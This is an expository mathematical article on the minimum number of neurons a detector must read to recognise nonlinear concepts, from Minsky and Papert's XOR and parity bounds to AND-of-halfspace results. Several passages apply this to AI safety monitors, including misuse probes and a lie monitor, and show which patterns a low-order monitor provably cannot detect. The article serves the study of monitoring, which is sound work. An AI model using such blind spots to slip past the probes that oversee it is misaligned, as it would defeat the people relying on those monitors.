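# Lower bounds on how many neurons a nonlinear concept must span

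## What does it mean to ask how many neurons a concept needs?

An artificial neural network computes its output by passing numbers through many neurons, which some papers call units and theorists often call gates. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In the earliest model, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, a neuron outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Most networks today use neurons with graded outputs. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form a vector. A language model produces such a vector in every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes.

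Much research on these networks looks for concepts in the vectors. A concept here is a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. The theory treats it as a Boolean function, a rule that assigns yes or no to each pattern of activity in the neurons. Some concepts depend on one neuron and others on hundreds. For some concepts, no weighted sum of the neurons gives the right answer, however many neurons it includes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this last case famous in *Perceptrons* (1969), their study of the learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced about a decade earlier. Mathematicians have since proved many lower bounds, which show that no detector below a certain size can work. These bounds concern several quantities, and "how many neurons" can mean any of them.

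### Linear separability and probes

A concept is linearly separable when some weighted sum of neuron activations exceeds a threshold on every pattern where the concept holds and on no other pattern. If each pattern is a point in space, with one axis per neuron, the threshold defines a flat boundary, which is a line for two neurons, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, state that a single neuron can separate a finite set of positive examples from a finite set of negative examples if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets do not touch. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point in it.

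The share of concepts that are linearly separable falls quickly as the number of neurons grows. With two on-off neurons, 14 of the 16 possible concepts are linearly separable. The count is 104 of 256 for three neurons, 1,882 of 65,536 for four, and 94,572 of about 4.3 billion for five.

A linear probe is the practical counterpart of a separating boundary. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to predict whether a concept is present. A linear one computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest design averages one weighted sum over all the tokens of a prompt, while others pass the activations through a small network first. Probes add little computation because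 the model has already computed the activations. Google has deployed them against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Anyone who builds such a monitor has to decide how many neurons it will read and whether it can combine them nonlinearly. If the concept is not linearly separable in the layer, no linear probe can classify every pattern correctly, however much training data it gets. A lower bound gives a size below which no detector can do so.

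### XOR on two neurons

The only concepts on two neurons that fail the test are XOR ("exclusive or"), which holds when exactly one neuron is on, and its negation. XOR is the two-neuron case of parity, which holds when an odd number of neurons are on.

Suppose the concept holds exactly when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where x₁ and x₂ are the two neurons, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is the bias. Each of the four patterns then puts one condition on the weights and bias.

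| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition on the weights | AND unit | x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b > 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b > 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No numbers satisfy both, so no weighted sum decides XOR. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) uses the same four conditions in its proof and credits the theorem to Minsky and Papert. The hull condition also rules out a weighted sum, because the segment joining the two positive points crosses the segment joining the two negative points at (½, ½).

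That argument does not depend on how often each pattern occurs, but another property of XOR does. Suppose the four patterns are equally likely. If x₁ is on, XOR holds only when x₂ is off, which happens half the time, so the chance that XOR holds is still one half. The same is true when x₁ is off, and when we know only x₂. Each neuron alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about XOR, while the pair gives 1 bit, the full answer. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call this the canonical example of synergy, information that a group carries and its individual members do not. For the AND of two neurons, which holds when both are on, each neuron alone gives 0.311 bits and the pair gives 0.811, according to the worked figures in *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025).

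The zero depends on the input distribution. If x₂ is on 90% of the time, independently of x₁, then the guess "XOR holds when x₁ is off" is right 90% of the time. A monitor that reads one neuron therefore does rather well, even though XOR is still not linearly separable.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, fixed this failure by adding one hidden unit, a neuron between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit has a weight of +1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it computes AND. The output unit has weights of +1 from x₁ and x₂, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. The last column of the table shows its weighted sum, which is 1 on the two positive patterns and 0 on the others. The hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit, and the concept is linearly separable on these three inputs.

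This design lets the output unit take input directly from the original neurons. In a layered network, where the output unit takes input only from hidden units, XOR needs two hidden units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual solution: one unit for OR (at least one neuron is on), one for NAND (the neurons are not both on), and an output unit that takes the AND of the two. A single hidden threshold unit is not enough because the output unit could only copy, invert or ignore it. Each of these produces a linearly separable concept, and XOR is not linearly separable.

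### Four ways to count

A concept's support is the set of neurons whose value can change whether the concept holds. The support of XOR is two neurons. The support of a majority vote of 1,000 neurons, "more than 500 are on", is all 1,000, because any neuron determines the result when exactly 500 of the other 999 are on. Yet the majority vote is linear, since it can be computed by giving every neuron weight 1 and setting the threshold at 500.5.

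The order of a concept is the least k such that a weighted sum of terms, each depending on at most k neurons, decides the concept. Linearly separable concepts, such as the majority vote, have order 1, except for those that always or never hold. XOR has order 2, because the four inequalities rule out order 1 and the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ works, with the product x₁x₂ replacing the AND unit. Minsky and Papert used the word "order", but the modern name is threshold degree. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) defines it as the least degree of a polynomial whose sign is correct on every pattern. The two definitions agree for on-off neurons, since any function of k such neurons can be written as a weighted sum of products of at most k of them. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (Sherstov and Wu, 2019) lists other names,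 including "strong degree", "voting polynomial degree" and "sign degree".

The hidden-unit count is the smallest number of intermediate neurons a network needs to compute the concept. It is zero for the majority vote. For XOR, it is one if the output unit also receives the inputs directly, and two otherwise. A concept can have a low order but a high hidden-unit count, or the reverse, because order limits how many neurons each term can depend on but not the number of terms, while the hidden-unit count limits the number of hidden units but allows each to depend on every neuron.

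| Concept | Support | Order | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given neuron is on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| More than 500 of 1,000 neurons are on | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one of two neurons is on (XOR) | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Exactly 500 of 1,000 neurons are on | 1,000 | 2 | 1 or 2 |

The concept in the last row contains XOR. If 499 neurons are held on and another 499 off, the concept becomes "exactly one of the remaining two is on", which no weighted sum can decide. Order 2 is enough because the squared distance between the number of active neurons and 500 involves only single neurons and products of pairs.

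The counts so far concern one concept at a time, but a layer in a real network handles many. The fourth count, neurons per concept, is the size of the layer divided by the number of concepts. It can be below one because concepts can share neurons, which researchers call superposition. Zhang and colleagues bound the number of concepts by the number of distinct sets of neurons available to represent them. With 100 neurons and at most two per concept, the limit is 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 concepts. They add that counting sets does not guarantee that the neurons respond to different inputs. Neurons per concept also doesn't measure support, since a layer could average half a neuron per concept while every concept depends on every neuron.

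### What happens when the axes turn

Each neuron is one axis of activation space, but other axes can describe the same activation vectors. Rotating the axes preserves all distances between points and loses no information, but it changes what each coordinate represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two features each have their own neuron, and after a 45° rotation both neurons respond to both features.

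XOR shows how much the choice of axes matters for counting. Rotating the axes by 45° gives the coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. On the two negative patterns v is 0, and on the two positive ones it is about 0.71 or −0.71, so v alone decides the concept and the support drops from two neurons to one. The concept is still nonlinear, because XOR holds when v is far from zero in either direction, which takes two thresholds or a square to detect. No weighted sum of u and v can work, since any such sum is also a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂.

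What stayed the same in that example is the degree of the polynomial, which is 2 before and after. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a general version. They consider every invertible change of coordinates that combines a linear map with a shift, and ask which families of simple probes keep their power under all of them. If the family has a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients, the answer is the polynomials up to some degree, with linear probes as degree 1. A restriction to few neurons does not survive: a property can look accessible to sparse probes in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another. Polynomial degree thus belongs to the arrangement of the points, while support depends on the choice of axes as well. (Degree and order part company once neurons take graded values. The term v² reads a single neuron and has degree 2.)

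A concept spread over every neuron can still be linear. If one neuron in a layer of 1,000 determines a concept, we can rotate the layer so that the concept's direction has an equal component, about 0.03, along every axis. The support is then 1,000, but a linear probe with equal weights recovers the concept as well as the single neuron did. When researchers report that a network distributes a concept over a whole layer, they have usually found large support, which doesn't establish whether the order exceeds 1.

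Evidence suggests that a network's neurons are a somewhat special set of axes for describing it. If they were arbitrary, the number of neurons behind a concept would only reflect the choice of description. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They found that about 200 neurons in the model's MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, accounted for almost all of the behaviour. Circuits drawn from the blocks' outputs, where a linear map has already mixed the neurons together, were about 100 times larger than those drawn from the neurons.

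The effect is much weaker in a test of whether different models learn the same axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each unit of one language model with the most similar unit of another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation fell in all 12 pairs of models, so the difference is real, but most of the correlation remained after rotation. Counts of neurons are therefore most meaningful inside the MLP blocks and less meaningful in the residual stream, the running sum of all the blocks' outputs. The residual stream's coordinates are not strictly neurons, although papers often count them as such.

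### What the theory assumes

Most of the classical bounds assume an idealised setting in which every neuron is either on or off, all 2ⁿ patterns of n neurons can occur, and the detector must be right on every pattern.

XOR stops being hard if we drop any of these assumptions. With graded neurons, the coordinate v alone was enough to determine the concept. If the two neurons are never on together, XOR is the same as OR, and thresholding x₁ + x₂ at 0.5 computes it. If the detector may make mistakes, the same threshold is right on three of the four patterns, and how much the fourth matters depends on how often it occurs. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns, and a trained network will only ever produce a tiny fraction of them. Zhang and colleagues account for this in their definition by testing separation only on the data under study, so a concept that is separable on one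 dataset can be inseparable on a larger one.

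## How many neurons must a detector read together?

When neurons are either on or off and a detector has to be right on every pattern, we can work out the order of many concepts exactly. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, treated each term of a detector's weighted sum as a small test that reads a few neurons and returns 0 or 1. The order of a concept is the number of neurons that the largest test has to read, even with any number of tests and weights of any size. Minsky and Papert's inputs were the black or white points of a picture, but the proofs hold for any on-off neurons.

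Some properties that seem to involve a whole picture have low order. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, give convexity as an example. A figure is not convex if it contains two points but not the midpoint between them, so a detector can test every pair of points together with their midpoint and accept the figure if no test fails. Each test reads only three points, so the order of convexity is at most 3, however large the picture.

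### Order is the degree of a polynomial

Order equals threshold degree because we can rewrite any test as a weighted sum of products of the neurons it reads. Suppose a test reads k neurons. For each pattern on which it returns 1, we write a product with a factor xᵢ for every neuron i that is on and a factor 1 − xᵢ for every neuron i that is off. Each product equals 1 on its own pattern and 0 on the rest, so their sum equals the test. Multiplying out gives a weighted sum of products of at most k neurons. For example, the test "x₁ is on and x₂ is off" becomes x₁(1 − x₂) = x₁ − x₁x₂.

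Rewriting every test this way turns the detector's total into a polynomial of degree at most k, and the concept holds when this polynomial exceeds the threshold. Conversely, each term of a degree-k polynomial depends on at most k neurons, so it counts as a test. No concept on n neurons has order above n, because a single test could read all of them.

A low-order detector can still be very large. With 1,000 neurons, there are 500,501 products of at most two neurons, including the constant term, and about 41.6 billion products of at most four.

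### Parity has order n

Parity over n neurons requires the maximum degree, n. Suppose a polynomial p of degree d is positive when an odd number of the neurons are on and negative when an even number are. (If p is zero on any even patterns, subtracting a small enough constant makes it negative there.) Minsky and Papert prove in three steps that d must be at least n.

1. Reorder the neurons in all n! possible ways and average the resulting polynomials. Reordering never changes how many neurons are on, so each polynomial has the right sign on every pattern, and so does their average.
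2. In the average, all products of the same size have the same weight. If m neurons are on, the number of products of size j that equal 1 is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!, which is a polynomial of degree j in m. The whole average is therefore a polynomial q(m), of degree at most d, in the single variable m.
3. The signs of q(0), q(1), q(2), …, q(n) alternate, so q crosses zero at least n times. A polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere has at most d roots, which means that d ≥ n.

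With three neurons, q(m) = (m − ½)(m − 1½)(m − 2½) detects parity, where m is the number of active neurons. Its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −1.875, 0.375, −0.375 and 1.875, so it is positive when m is odd and negative when m is even. No quadratic can do this, because it would have to change sign three times. For the same reason, a detector for the parity of 1,000 neurons fails if each of its tests reads only 999 of them, no matter how many tests it has.

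The averaging step, now called symmetrization, works for every symmetric concept, one that depends only on how many neurons are on. The order of such a concept is the number of times the answer changes as the count rises from 0 to n. The lower bound follows from counting roots as before. For the upper bound, we place one root at each change. The resulting polynomial in m, the sum of the neurons, has degree equal to the order. On 1,000 neurons, "between 400 and 600 are on" has order 2, and "the number of active neurons is a multiple of three" has order 667. If we toss a coin to decide the answer for each count, the order will be close to 500.

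### How large the weights become

Minsky and Papert also showed that if a parity detector's total is above 2 on odd patterns and below 0 on even ones, its weight on the product of all n neurons must exceed 2ⁿ in size. For 20 neurons, that is more than a million.

The detector also has to include every possible product of neurons, and 20 neurons have 1,048,575 of them. If we switch off every neuron outside a nonempty set A, all products containing any of those neurons become zero, and the remaining products must compute parity on A. They can do so only if one of them contains every neuron in A. The only remaining product that does is the product of exactly the neurons in A, so the detector must include it.

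Both results depend on writing "off" as 0. If we write "off" as 1 and "on" as −1, the product of all n values is −1 when an odd number are on and 1 otherwise, so a single term with weight −1 is enough, though it still includes every neuron. Recoding can shrink the weights and remove terms, but it doesn't change the order.

Other concepts need huge weights in either notation. Below, Ω(…) means "at least a constant times", O(…) means "at most a constant times", and Θ(…) means both. For each fixed degree d, Podolskii's *Perceptrons of large weight* (2009) gives concepts that a degree-d polynomial can decide only if its whole-number weights total at least n^Ω(n^d). Johan Håstad had already proved this for d = 1, the ordinary weighted sum. No degree-d concept needs a total of more than n^O(n^d). According to Podolskii's *Lower Bound on Weights of Large Degree Threshold Functions* (2013), the necessary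 total can reach 2^Ω(2^(2n/5)) if the degree may grow with n.

Reading one more neuron per term can greatly reduce the total weight a detector needs. *A Small Decrease in the Degree of a Polynomial with a Given Sign Function Can Exponentially Increase Its Weight and Length* (Podolskii and Sherstov, 2010) describes concepts for which the weights must add up to exp(Θ(n)) at degree d, but only to O(n²) at degree d + 1. Order alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector is practical. Minsky and Papert similarly noted that their own low-order constructions have sharp thresholds, and that at order 4 or more even modest noise grows faster than the picture.

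### One-in-a-box and connectedness

Parity is an unusual concept, but everyday logical combinations can also have high order. OR and AND each have order 1, since OR holds when the number of active neurons is above zero and AND holds when it reaches its maximum. But an AND of ORs can have high order. Minsky and Papert divided the neurons into m boxes and considered the concept "every box contains at least one active neuron". Their one-in-a-box theorem states that if each box holds 4m² neurons, the order is at least m.

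Order m is also enough. If xᵢ is the number of active neurons in box i, the product x₁x₂…xₘ is positive exactly when no box is empty, and its degree is m. With ten boxes of 400 neurons, the order is therefore exactly 10. Since the total number of neurons is n = 4m³, the order is the cube root of n/4.

To prove the lower bound, Minsky and Papert average the detector over reorderings within each box, which turns it into a polynomial Q in the m counts. They then set xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² and let t run from 0 to 2m. When t is odd, one of the counts is zero, so Q cannot be positive. When t is even, every count is at least 1, so Q must be positive. Q therefore changes sign 2m times and has degree at least 2m in t. Each count is quadratic in t, so the degree of Q in the counts is at least m. The boxes need about 4m² neurons because the largest count this substitution produces is (2m − 1)².

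An example with 12 neurons, in three boxes of four, shows how a detector of order 2, which reads two neurons at a time, can fail. After we average over all rearrangements of the boxes and of the neurons inside them, the detector's total depends on only three numbers: how many neurons are active, how many active pairs share a box, and how many active pairs lie in different boxes. These numbers are 6, 6 and 9 both when one box has four active neurons and the others have one each, and when two boxes have three each and the last has none. The concept holds in only one of these cases, so no detector of order 2 can decide it. Shuffling each case at random in the same way gives a pair of 2-wise indistinguishable distributions, which are identical on every pair of neurons.

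The theorem also shows that no detector of fixed order can tell whether a figure is connected on grids of every size. A figure is connected if a path through adjacent squares of the figure joins any two of its squares. Take a grid of 2m + 1 rows with 4m² squares each, and fill in every odd-numbered row. The figure is then connected exactly when each even-numbered row contains at least one filled square. This is the one-in-a-box concept, so the order is at least m and grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares. Minsky and Papert improved this to the square root in a note added in proof. On a torus, a grid whose opposite edges meet, they showed that the order is proportional to the number of squares. For a torus of 100 by 100 squares, they put the requirement at many hundreds of points per test.

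Parity and connectedness are both easy for a computer that works step by step. A program can find the parity of n neurons by going through them in turn and remembering one bit. Minsky and Papert gave an algorithm that tests connectedness while keeping track of just two positions on the grid. A high order means only that a detector can't reach the answer by weighing many pieces of evidence at once when each piece comes from just a few neurons.

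### Deeper combinations of AND and OR

For concepts with two layers of logic, the one-in-a-box theorem is close to the worst case. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio proved that any OR of polynomially many ANDs has order O(n^(1/3) log n), and negating the concept gives the same limit for ANDs of ORs. Additional layers can raise the order, but for 45 years the only improvement on the cube-root lower bound was a factor of some power of log n, which Ryan O'Donnell and Servedio found in 2003.

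*Breaking the Minsky-Papert Barrier for Constant-Depth Circuits* (Sherstov, 2014) gives formulas with k alternating layers of AND and OR whose order is Ω(n^((k−1)/(2k−1))). The exponent is 1/3 for two layers, 2/5 for three and 3/7 for four, and approaches 1/2 as k grows. These formulas use each neuron only once, and no such formula can have order above O(√n).

Circuits that use neurons repeatedly can exceed this limit. Bun and Thaler (2021) showed in *The Large-Error Approximate Degree of AC0* that surjectivity has order roughly √n. In this fairly natural concept, the neurons encode a list of numbers, and the question is whether the list contains every number in some range. Sherstov and Wu (2019) raised the order to n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, using circuits whose number of layers depends on ε but not on n. A few layers of AND and OR can therefore define concepts that can be detected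 only by reading nearly all the neurons together.

### Two easy concepts can make a hard one

All of these examples combine many parts, but two can be enough. Suppose we can detect "the model believes P" and "the model asserts not-P", and want a monitor that flags when both hold, which would make the assertion a lie. If each concept has its own neuron, we can add the two neurons and use a threshold of 1.5, since the sum is 2 when both are on and at most 1 otherwise. This works because an active neuron contributes exactly 1, so the belief neuron can't make up for an inactive assertion neuron.

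Now suppose that each concept is a majority vote of its own group of 999 neurons. Both votes have order 1, but in the total number of active neurons, a surplus in one group can offset a shortfall in the other. If 500 neurons are on in each group, both concepts hold and the total is 1,000. If all 999 belief neurons but only 499 assertion neurons are on, the total is higher, at 1,498, but only the belief holds.

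Giving the two groups different weights, w₁ and w₂, doesn't help. For the monitor to work, 500w₁ + 500w₂ must exceed the threshold and 999w₁ + 499w₂ must not, so w₂ > 499w₁. Swapping the groups gives w₁ > 499w₂. Both inequalities can hold only if the weights are negative, but then the total is highest when every neuron is off, and neither concept holds in that case. By the averaging argument, varying the weights within a group makes no difference. The order of the combined concept is therefore at least 2.

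The order of an XOR is at most the sum of the orders of the two concepts, so for two majorities it is at most 2, whatever the size of the groups. To detect that exactly one majority holds, we can subtract each group's threshold from its total, which gives a positive number if that majority holds and a negative number if not. The product of the two numbers is negative exactly when one majority holds without the other. AND and OR have no such bound. Minsky and Papert's And/Or theorem states that the AND and the OR of two concepts of order 1 can each have arbitrarily high order.

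Their proof used three groups of neurons, A, B and C, and the concept "A and B each have more active neurons than C". Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, noticed that the proof produced one pair of concepts with a hard AND and another with a hard OR, but did not guarantee that a single pair had both properties. They repaired it using majority votes on separate groups, as in the lie example.

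The proof for AND uses two groups of neurons of equal, even size. Let u and v be the number of active neurons in each group, minus half the group's size. The combined concept holds when u and v are both positive. Suppose some fixed degree were enough for groups of every size. Averaging then gives a polynomial in u and v for each size. If we rescale each polynomial so that its squared coefficients sum to 1, some sequence of them converges to a single polynomial that works for all whole-number values of u and v, except that it may be zero in places.

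Let h be the sum of that polynomial's terms of highest degree. Far from the origin, h outweighs the other terms, so it can't be negative where u and v are both positive, and it can't be positive anywhere else. Take u and v positive. If the degree of h is even, h(−u, −v) = h(u, v). The left side can't be positive and the right side can't be negative, so both are zero. If the degree is odd, h(−u, v) = −h(u, −v). Neither h(−u, v) nor h(u, −v) can be positive, so again both are zero. In either case, h is zero on a whole quadrant and therefore zero everywhere, which contradicts its definition. This last step adapts an argument from *UPPcc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (Bun and Juvekar, 2026), which applies it to the terms of lowest degree, close to the origin.

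### How fast the order of an AND grows

The And/Or theorem shows that the order grows without limit but not how quickly. The growth rate depends on how well a ratio of two polynomials can approximate each concept. Let f and g be +1 when their concept holds and −1 when it doesn't. Then f + g − 1 is 1 if both hold and at most −1 otherwise, so its sign stays correct if we replace f and g with approximations whose errors add up to less than 1. Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman used ratios of polynomials as the approximations. Multiplying the resulting expression by the denominators, which can be made positive, gives a polynomial with the same sign.

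The two groups of 999 neurons make a good example. Let s be the number of active neurons in a group minus the number of inactive ones, which is an odd number between −999 and 999. Define N(s) = (s + 1)(s + 2)(s + 4)…(s + 1024), a product of 11 factors, and use the ratio

(N(s) − N(−s)) / (N(s) + N(−s)).

If s is positive, it lies between two neighbouring powers of 2 or equals one of them. The factors of N that match those powers make N(−s) less than 3% of the size of N(s), so the ratio is within 0.07 of 1. If s is negative, the ratio is within 0.07 of −1. If we substitute one such ratio for f and another for g, then clear the denominators, we get a polynomial of degree 21. The lie concept on these 1,998 neurons therefore has order at most 21. Doubling the size of the groups adds one factor to N, so the order grows no faster than log n.

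*The Intersection of Two Halfspaces Has High Threshold Degree* (Sherstov, 2009) shows that this method is nearly the best possible. If two concepts, each of which sometimes holds, depend on separate neurons and their AND has order d, then ratios of degree at most 4d approximate the two concepts with errors that add up to less than 1. A detector therefore gains at most a constant factor by mixing the two groups of neurons in more complicated ways. Since a majority vote needs ratios of degree proportional to log n, the AND of two majorities has order Θ(log n).

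The order can be much higher when the votes have unequal weights. In an example from the same paper, the neurons form √n tiers of √n neurons, and each tier has twice the weight of the one before. The AND of two such votes has order Θ(√n). Sherstov (2009), in *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials*, then showed that choosing the weights at random from a suitable exponentially large range produces, with probability at least 1 − e^(−n/12), two linear concepts whose AND has the maximum order, Θ(n). According to Bun and Juvekar, Sherstov later gave an explicit example.

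| The two concepts, on about n neurons each | Order of their AND |
|---|---|
| Two single neurons | 1 |
| Two majority votes | Θ(log n) |
| A majority vote and the hardest weighted vote | about √n |
| Two votes with √n tiers of doubling weights | Θ(√n) |
| The hardest pair of weighted votes | Θ(n) |

The range of possible totals explains much of the difference. The ratio above needs roughly one factor for each doubling between the smallest and largest distance from the threshold. A majority vote has about log₂ n doublings, but there can be about n if the weights range up to 2ⁿ. A wide range doesn't guarantee that the concept is hard, though. With weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, the heaviest neuron can decide the vote alone, and the concept is then as easy as a single neuron. Much of Sherstov's work went into showing that random weights don't allow this kind of simplification.

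The problem disappears when the scores stay a safe distance from the threshold. Bun and Juvekar show that if two scores lie between −1 and 1 and stay at least η away from zero, a polynomial of degree O(log(1/η)) in the scores decides whether both are negative. If the scores of a belief probe and an assertion probe always stay at least 1% of the maximum score away from their thresholds, eight doublings cover the range, and the ratio construction gives a polynomial of degree at most 16, however many neurons the probes read. The worst pairs of probes are hard because some patterns give scores extremely close to the threshold.

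Order also matters for training. If a concept has order d, adding all products of up to d neurons as inputs makes it linearly separable, and ordinary methods for linear classifiers can then learn it in time polynomial in the total number of inputs. This doesn't help with the hardest AND of two linear concepts, because the detector needs exp(Θ(n)) products even if we select only the useful ones. Bun and Juvekar cite a faster 2026 algorithm by Alman, Patel and Servedio that learns the AND of two linear concepts in n dimensions in roughly 2^√n time, without relying on a small set of features.

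### When no small set of features is enough

A lower bound on order rules out tests that read few neurons, but some other collection of features might still work. In October 2026, Bun and Juvekar proved a much broader limit for threshold-of-majority circuits, which have one hidden layer of majority votes and an output unit with arbitrary weights. They found a concept F that a small circuit of this kind can compute, but computing the AND of two copies of F on separate inputs requires one of size 2^Ω(√n).

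F takes two lists of d whole numbers in binary. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and holds if the total is zero or less. Each number is a weighted sum of its bits, so the total is a weighted sum of ANDs of at most two bits. F therefore has order at most 2. If each number has about d bits, the number of hidden units is polynomial in the input length.

Bun and Juvekar proved that the AND is hard by bounding the number of features it needs. One party describes the first lists with features, another party describes the second lists, and a weighted sum of the matching features must always have the right sign. The features can be any functions, and d + 1 are enough for F itself. Bun and Juvekar replaced the lists with points on a high-dimensional sphere and averaged over rotations, much as Minsky and Papert averaged over reorderings. The weighted sum then becomes a smooth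 function of two numbers, one for each copy of F, that must be positive in three quadrants and negative in the fourth. No polynomial can have those signs, so the smooth function must be exponentially small near the origin, where nearly all pairs of random points land. By a theorem of Jürgen Forster, a sum that small on average requires exponentially many features. Before this proof, the largest known increase from an AND was to about n^(log n).

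The authors asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for ideas on improving the earlier result, and it produced complete proofs with n^(1/4) in place of √n. They then simplified and strengthened the argument with the model's help.

Suppose we train a linear probe for each new concept on one fixed set of features. To handle every AND of two linear concepts on n on-off neurons, the set needs 2^Ω(√n) features. A particular AND can be easy, because the features can include its two parts.

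These results hold only if the detector must be right on every pattern. In the lie example, a monitor that never raises a flag is wrong only when both concepts hold. One that reports only the belief is wrong only when the belief holds without the assertion, and one that reports only the assertion is wrong only when the assertion holds without the belief. These cases can't overlap, so at least one of the monitors is wrong no more than a third of the time, whatever the distribution of patterns. But if lies make up 1% of cases, the monitor that never raises a flag is useless even though it is right 99% of the time.

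An extra layer of thresholds removes the difficulty without allowing any mistakes. Minsky and Papert noted in 1967 that two hidden threshold units solve their And/Or example, one for each part, with an output unit that checks whether both are on. Two hidden units are enough even where the order is proportional to n. The hard concept of 2026 can be computed in the same way, with two small circuits for F side by side and one more unit to combine them. A lie monitor can apply this by comparing the belief score and the assertion score with their own thresholds before combining the results. If it adds the raw scores first, a very strong belief signal can hide the absence of a contrary assertion.

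## What can a monitor that reads a few neurons at a time never detect?

A concept's order is the number of neurons that some term of a perfect detector must read. There are collections of positive and negative cases that look identical on every set containing fewer neurons than the order.

Two distributions over neuron patterns are k-wise indistinguishable if, for every set of k neurons, each on-off pattern of those neurons has the same probability under both. Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues (2016) proved in *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets* that a concept has order above k exactly when two such distributions exist, one containing only positive cases and the other only negative cases. If a model's neuron patterns followed these distributions, a monitor that read k neurons would flag positive and negative cases at the same rate, whatever rule it used.

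### Parity on three neurons

Parity on three neurons has order 3, so there should be two distributions that agree on every pair of neurons. The columns below give two such distributions when all patterns within a column are equally likely.

| Even number on | Odd number on |
|---|---|
| 000 | 001 |
| 011 | 010 |
| 101 | 100 |
| 110 | 111 |

In both columns, the first two neurons take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each. The same is true of the other two pairs. With n neurons, any values of n − 1 of them leave one setting of the last neuron that makes the number of 1s even and one that makes it odd. Reading 999 of 1,000 neurons therefore gives a monitor no information about their parity, while reading all 1,000 determines it.

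A concept of this kind can stay hidden even when neurons are strongly correlated. Bogdanov and colleagues give the example of adding an exact copy of every neuron. Each neuron is then perfectly correlated with its copy, but the two distributions still agree on every set of n − 1 neurons.

### Why the two statements are equivalent

To prove one direction, suppose a pair of distributions is k-wise indistinguishable and a detector adds up tests that each read at most k neurons. Each test has the same average under both distributions, because the neurons it reads have the same joint distribution in both. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the detector's total also has the same average under both. But a perfect detector's total would be above the threshold on every positive case and at or below it on every negative case, so its two averages would differ, and therefore no perfect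 detector of order k can exist.

For the converse, suppose that no detector of order k works. We can treat each pattern as a point in a larger space, whose coordinates are the values of all products of at most k neurons. A detector of order k is a flat boundary in this space, so no flat boundary separates the positive points from the negative ones. The convex hulls of the two sets must therefore intersect, so some weighted average of positive points equals some weighted average of negative points.

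The weights in each average are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they define one probability distribution over positive patterns and another over negative patterns. Every product of at most k neurons has the same mean under both. Those means determine the probability of every pattern on any k neurons, so the two distributions are k-wise indistinguishable. For XOR and k = 1, the shared average is the crossing point (½, ½).

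By linear-programming duality, either a set of linear inequalities has a solution or there is a certificate that it has none. Here, the inequalities describe the detector, and the pair of distributions is the certificate.

The lie monitor from the previous section, with one majority vote of 999 neurons for belief and another for assertion, has a simple certificate. In the cases with a lie, 500 random neurons are on in each group. In the cases without one, a group chosen by coin toss has all 999 neurons on, and the other has one random neuron on. Each neuron is on 500/999 of the time in both sets of cases, so an alarm on any single neuron goes off as often without a lie as with one. Adding up all the neurons doesn't help, because the total is always 1,000.

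The worst pairs of weighted votes are much harder to monitor. Their AND has order Θ(n), so some mix of positive cases looks the same as some mix of negative cases on every set of neurons up to a fixed fraction of the total.

### The link to secret sharing

Cryptographers construct such pairs of distributions for secret sharing. A secret-sharing scheme divides a secret among n parties so that any k of them together learn nothing about it, while a large enough group can recover it. To share one bit, a dealer draws a pattern from one distribution if the bit is 0 and from the other if it is 1, then gives each party one entry. Any k parties learn nothing about the bit because the distributions are k-wise indistinguishable. The concept is the rule for recovering the bit from the entries. If that rule is parity, all n parties have to cooperate.

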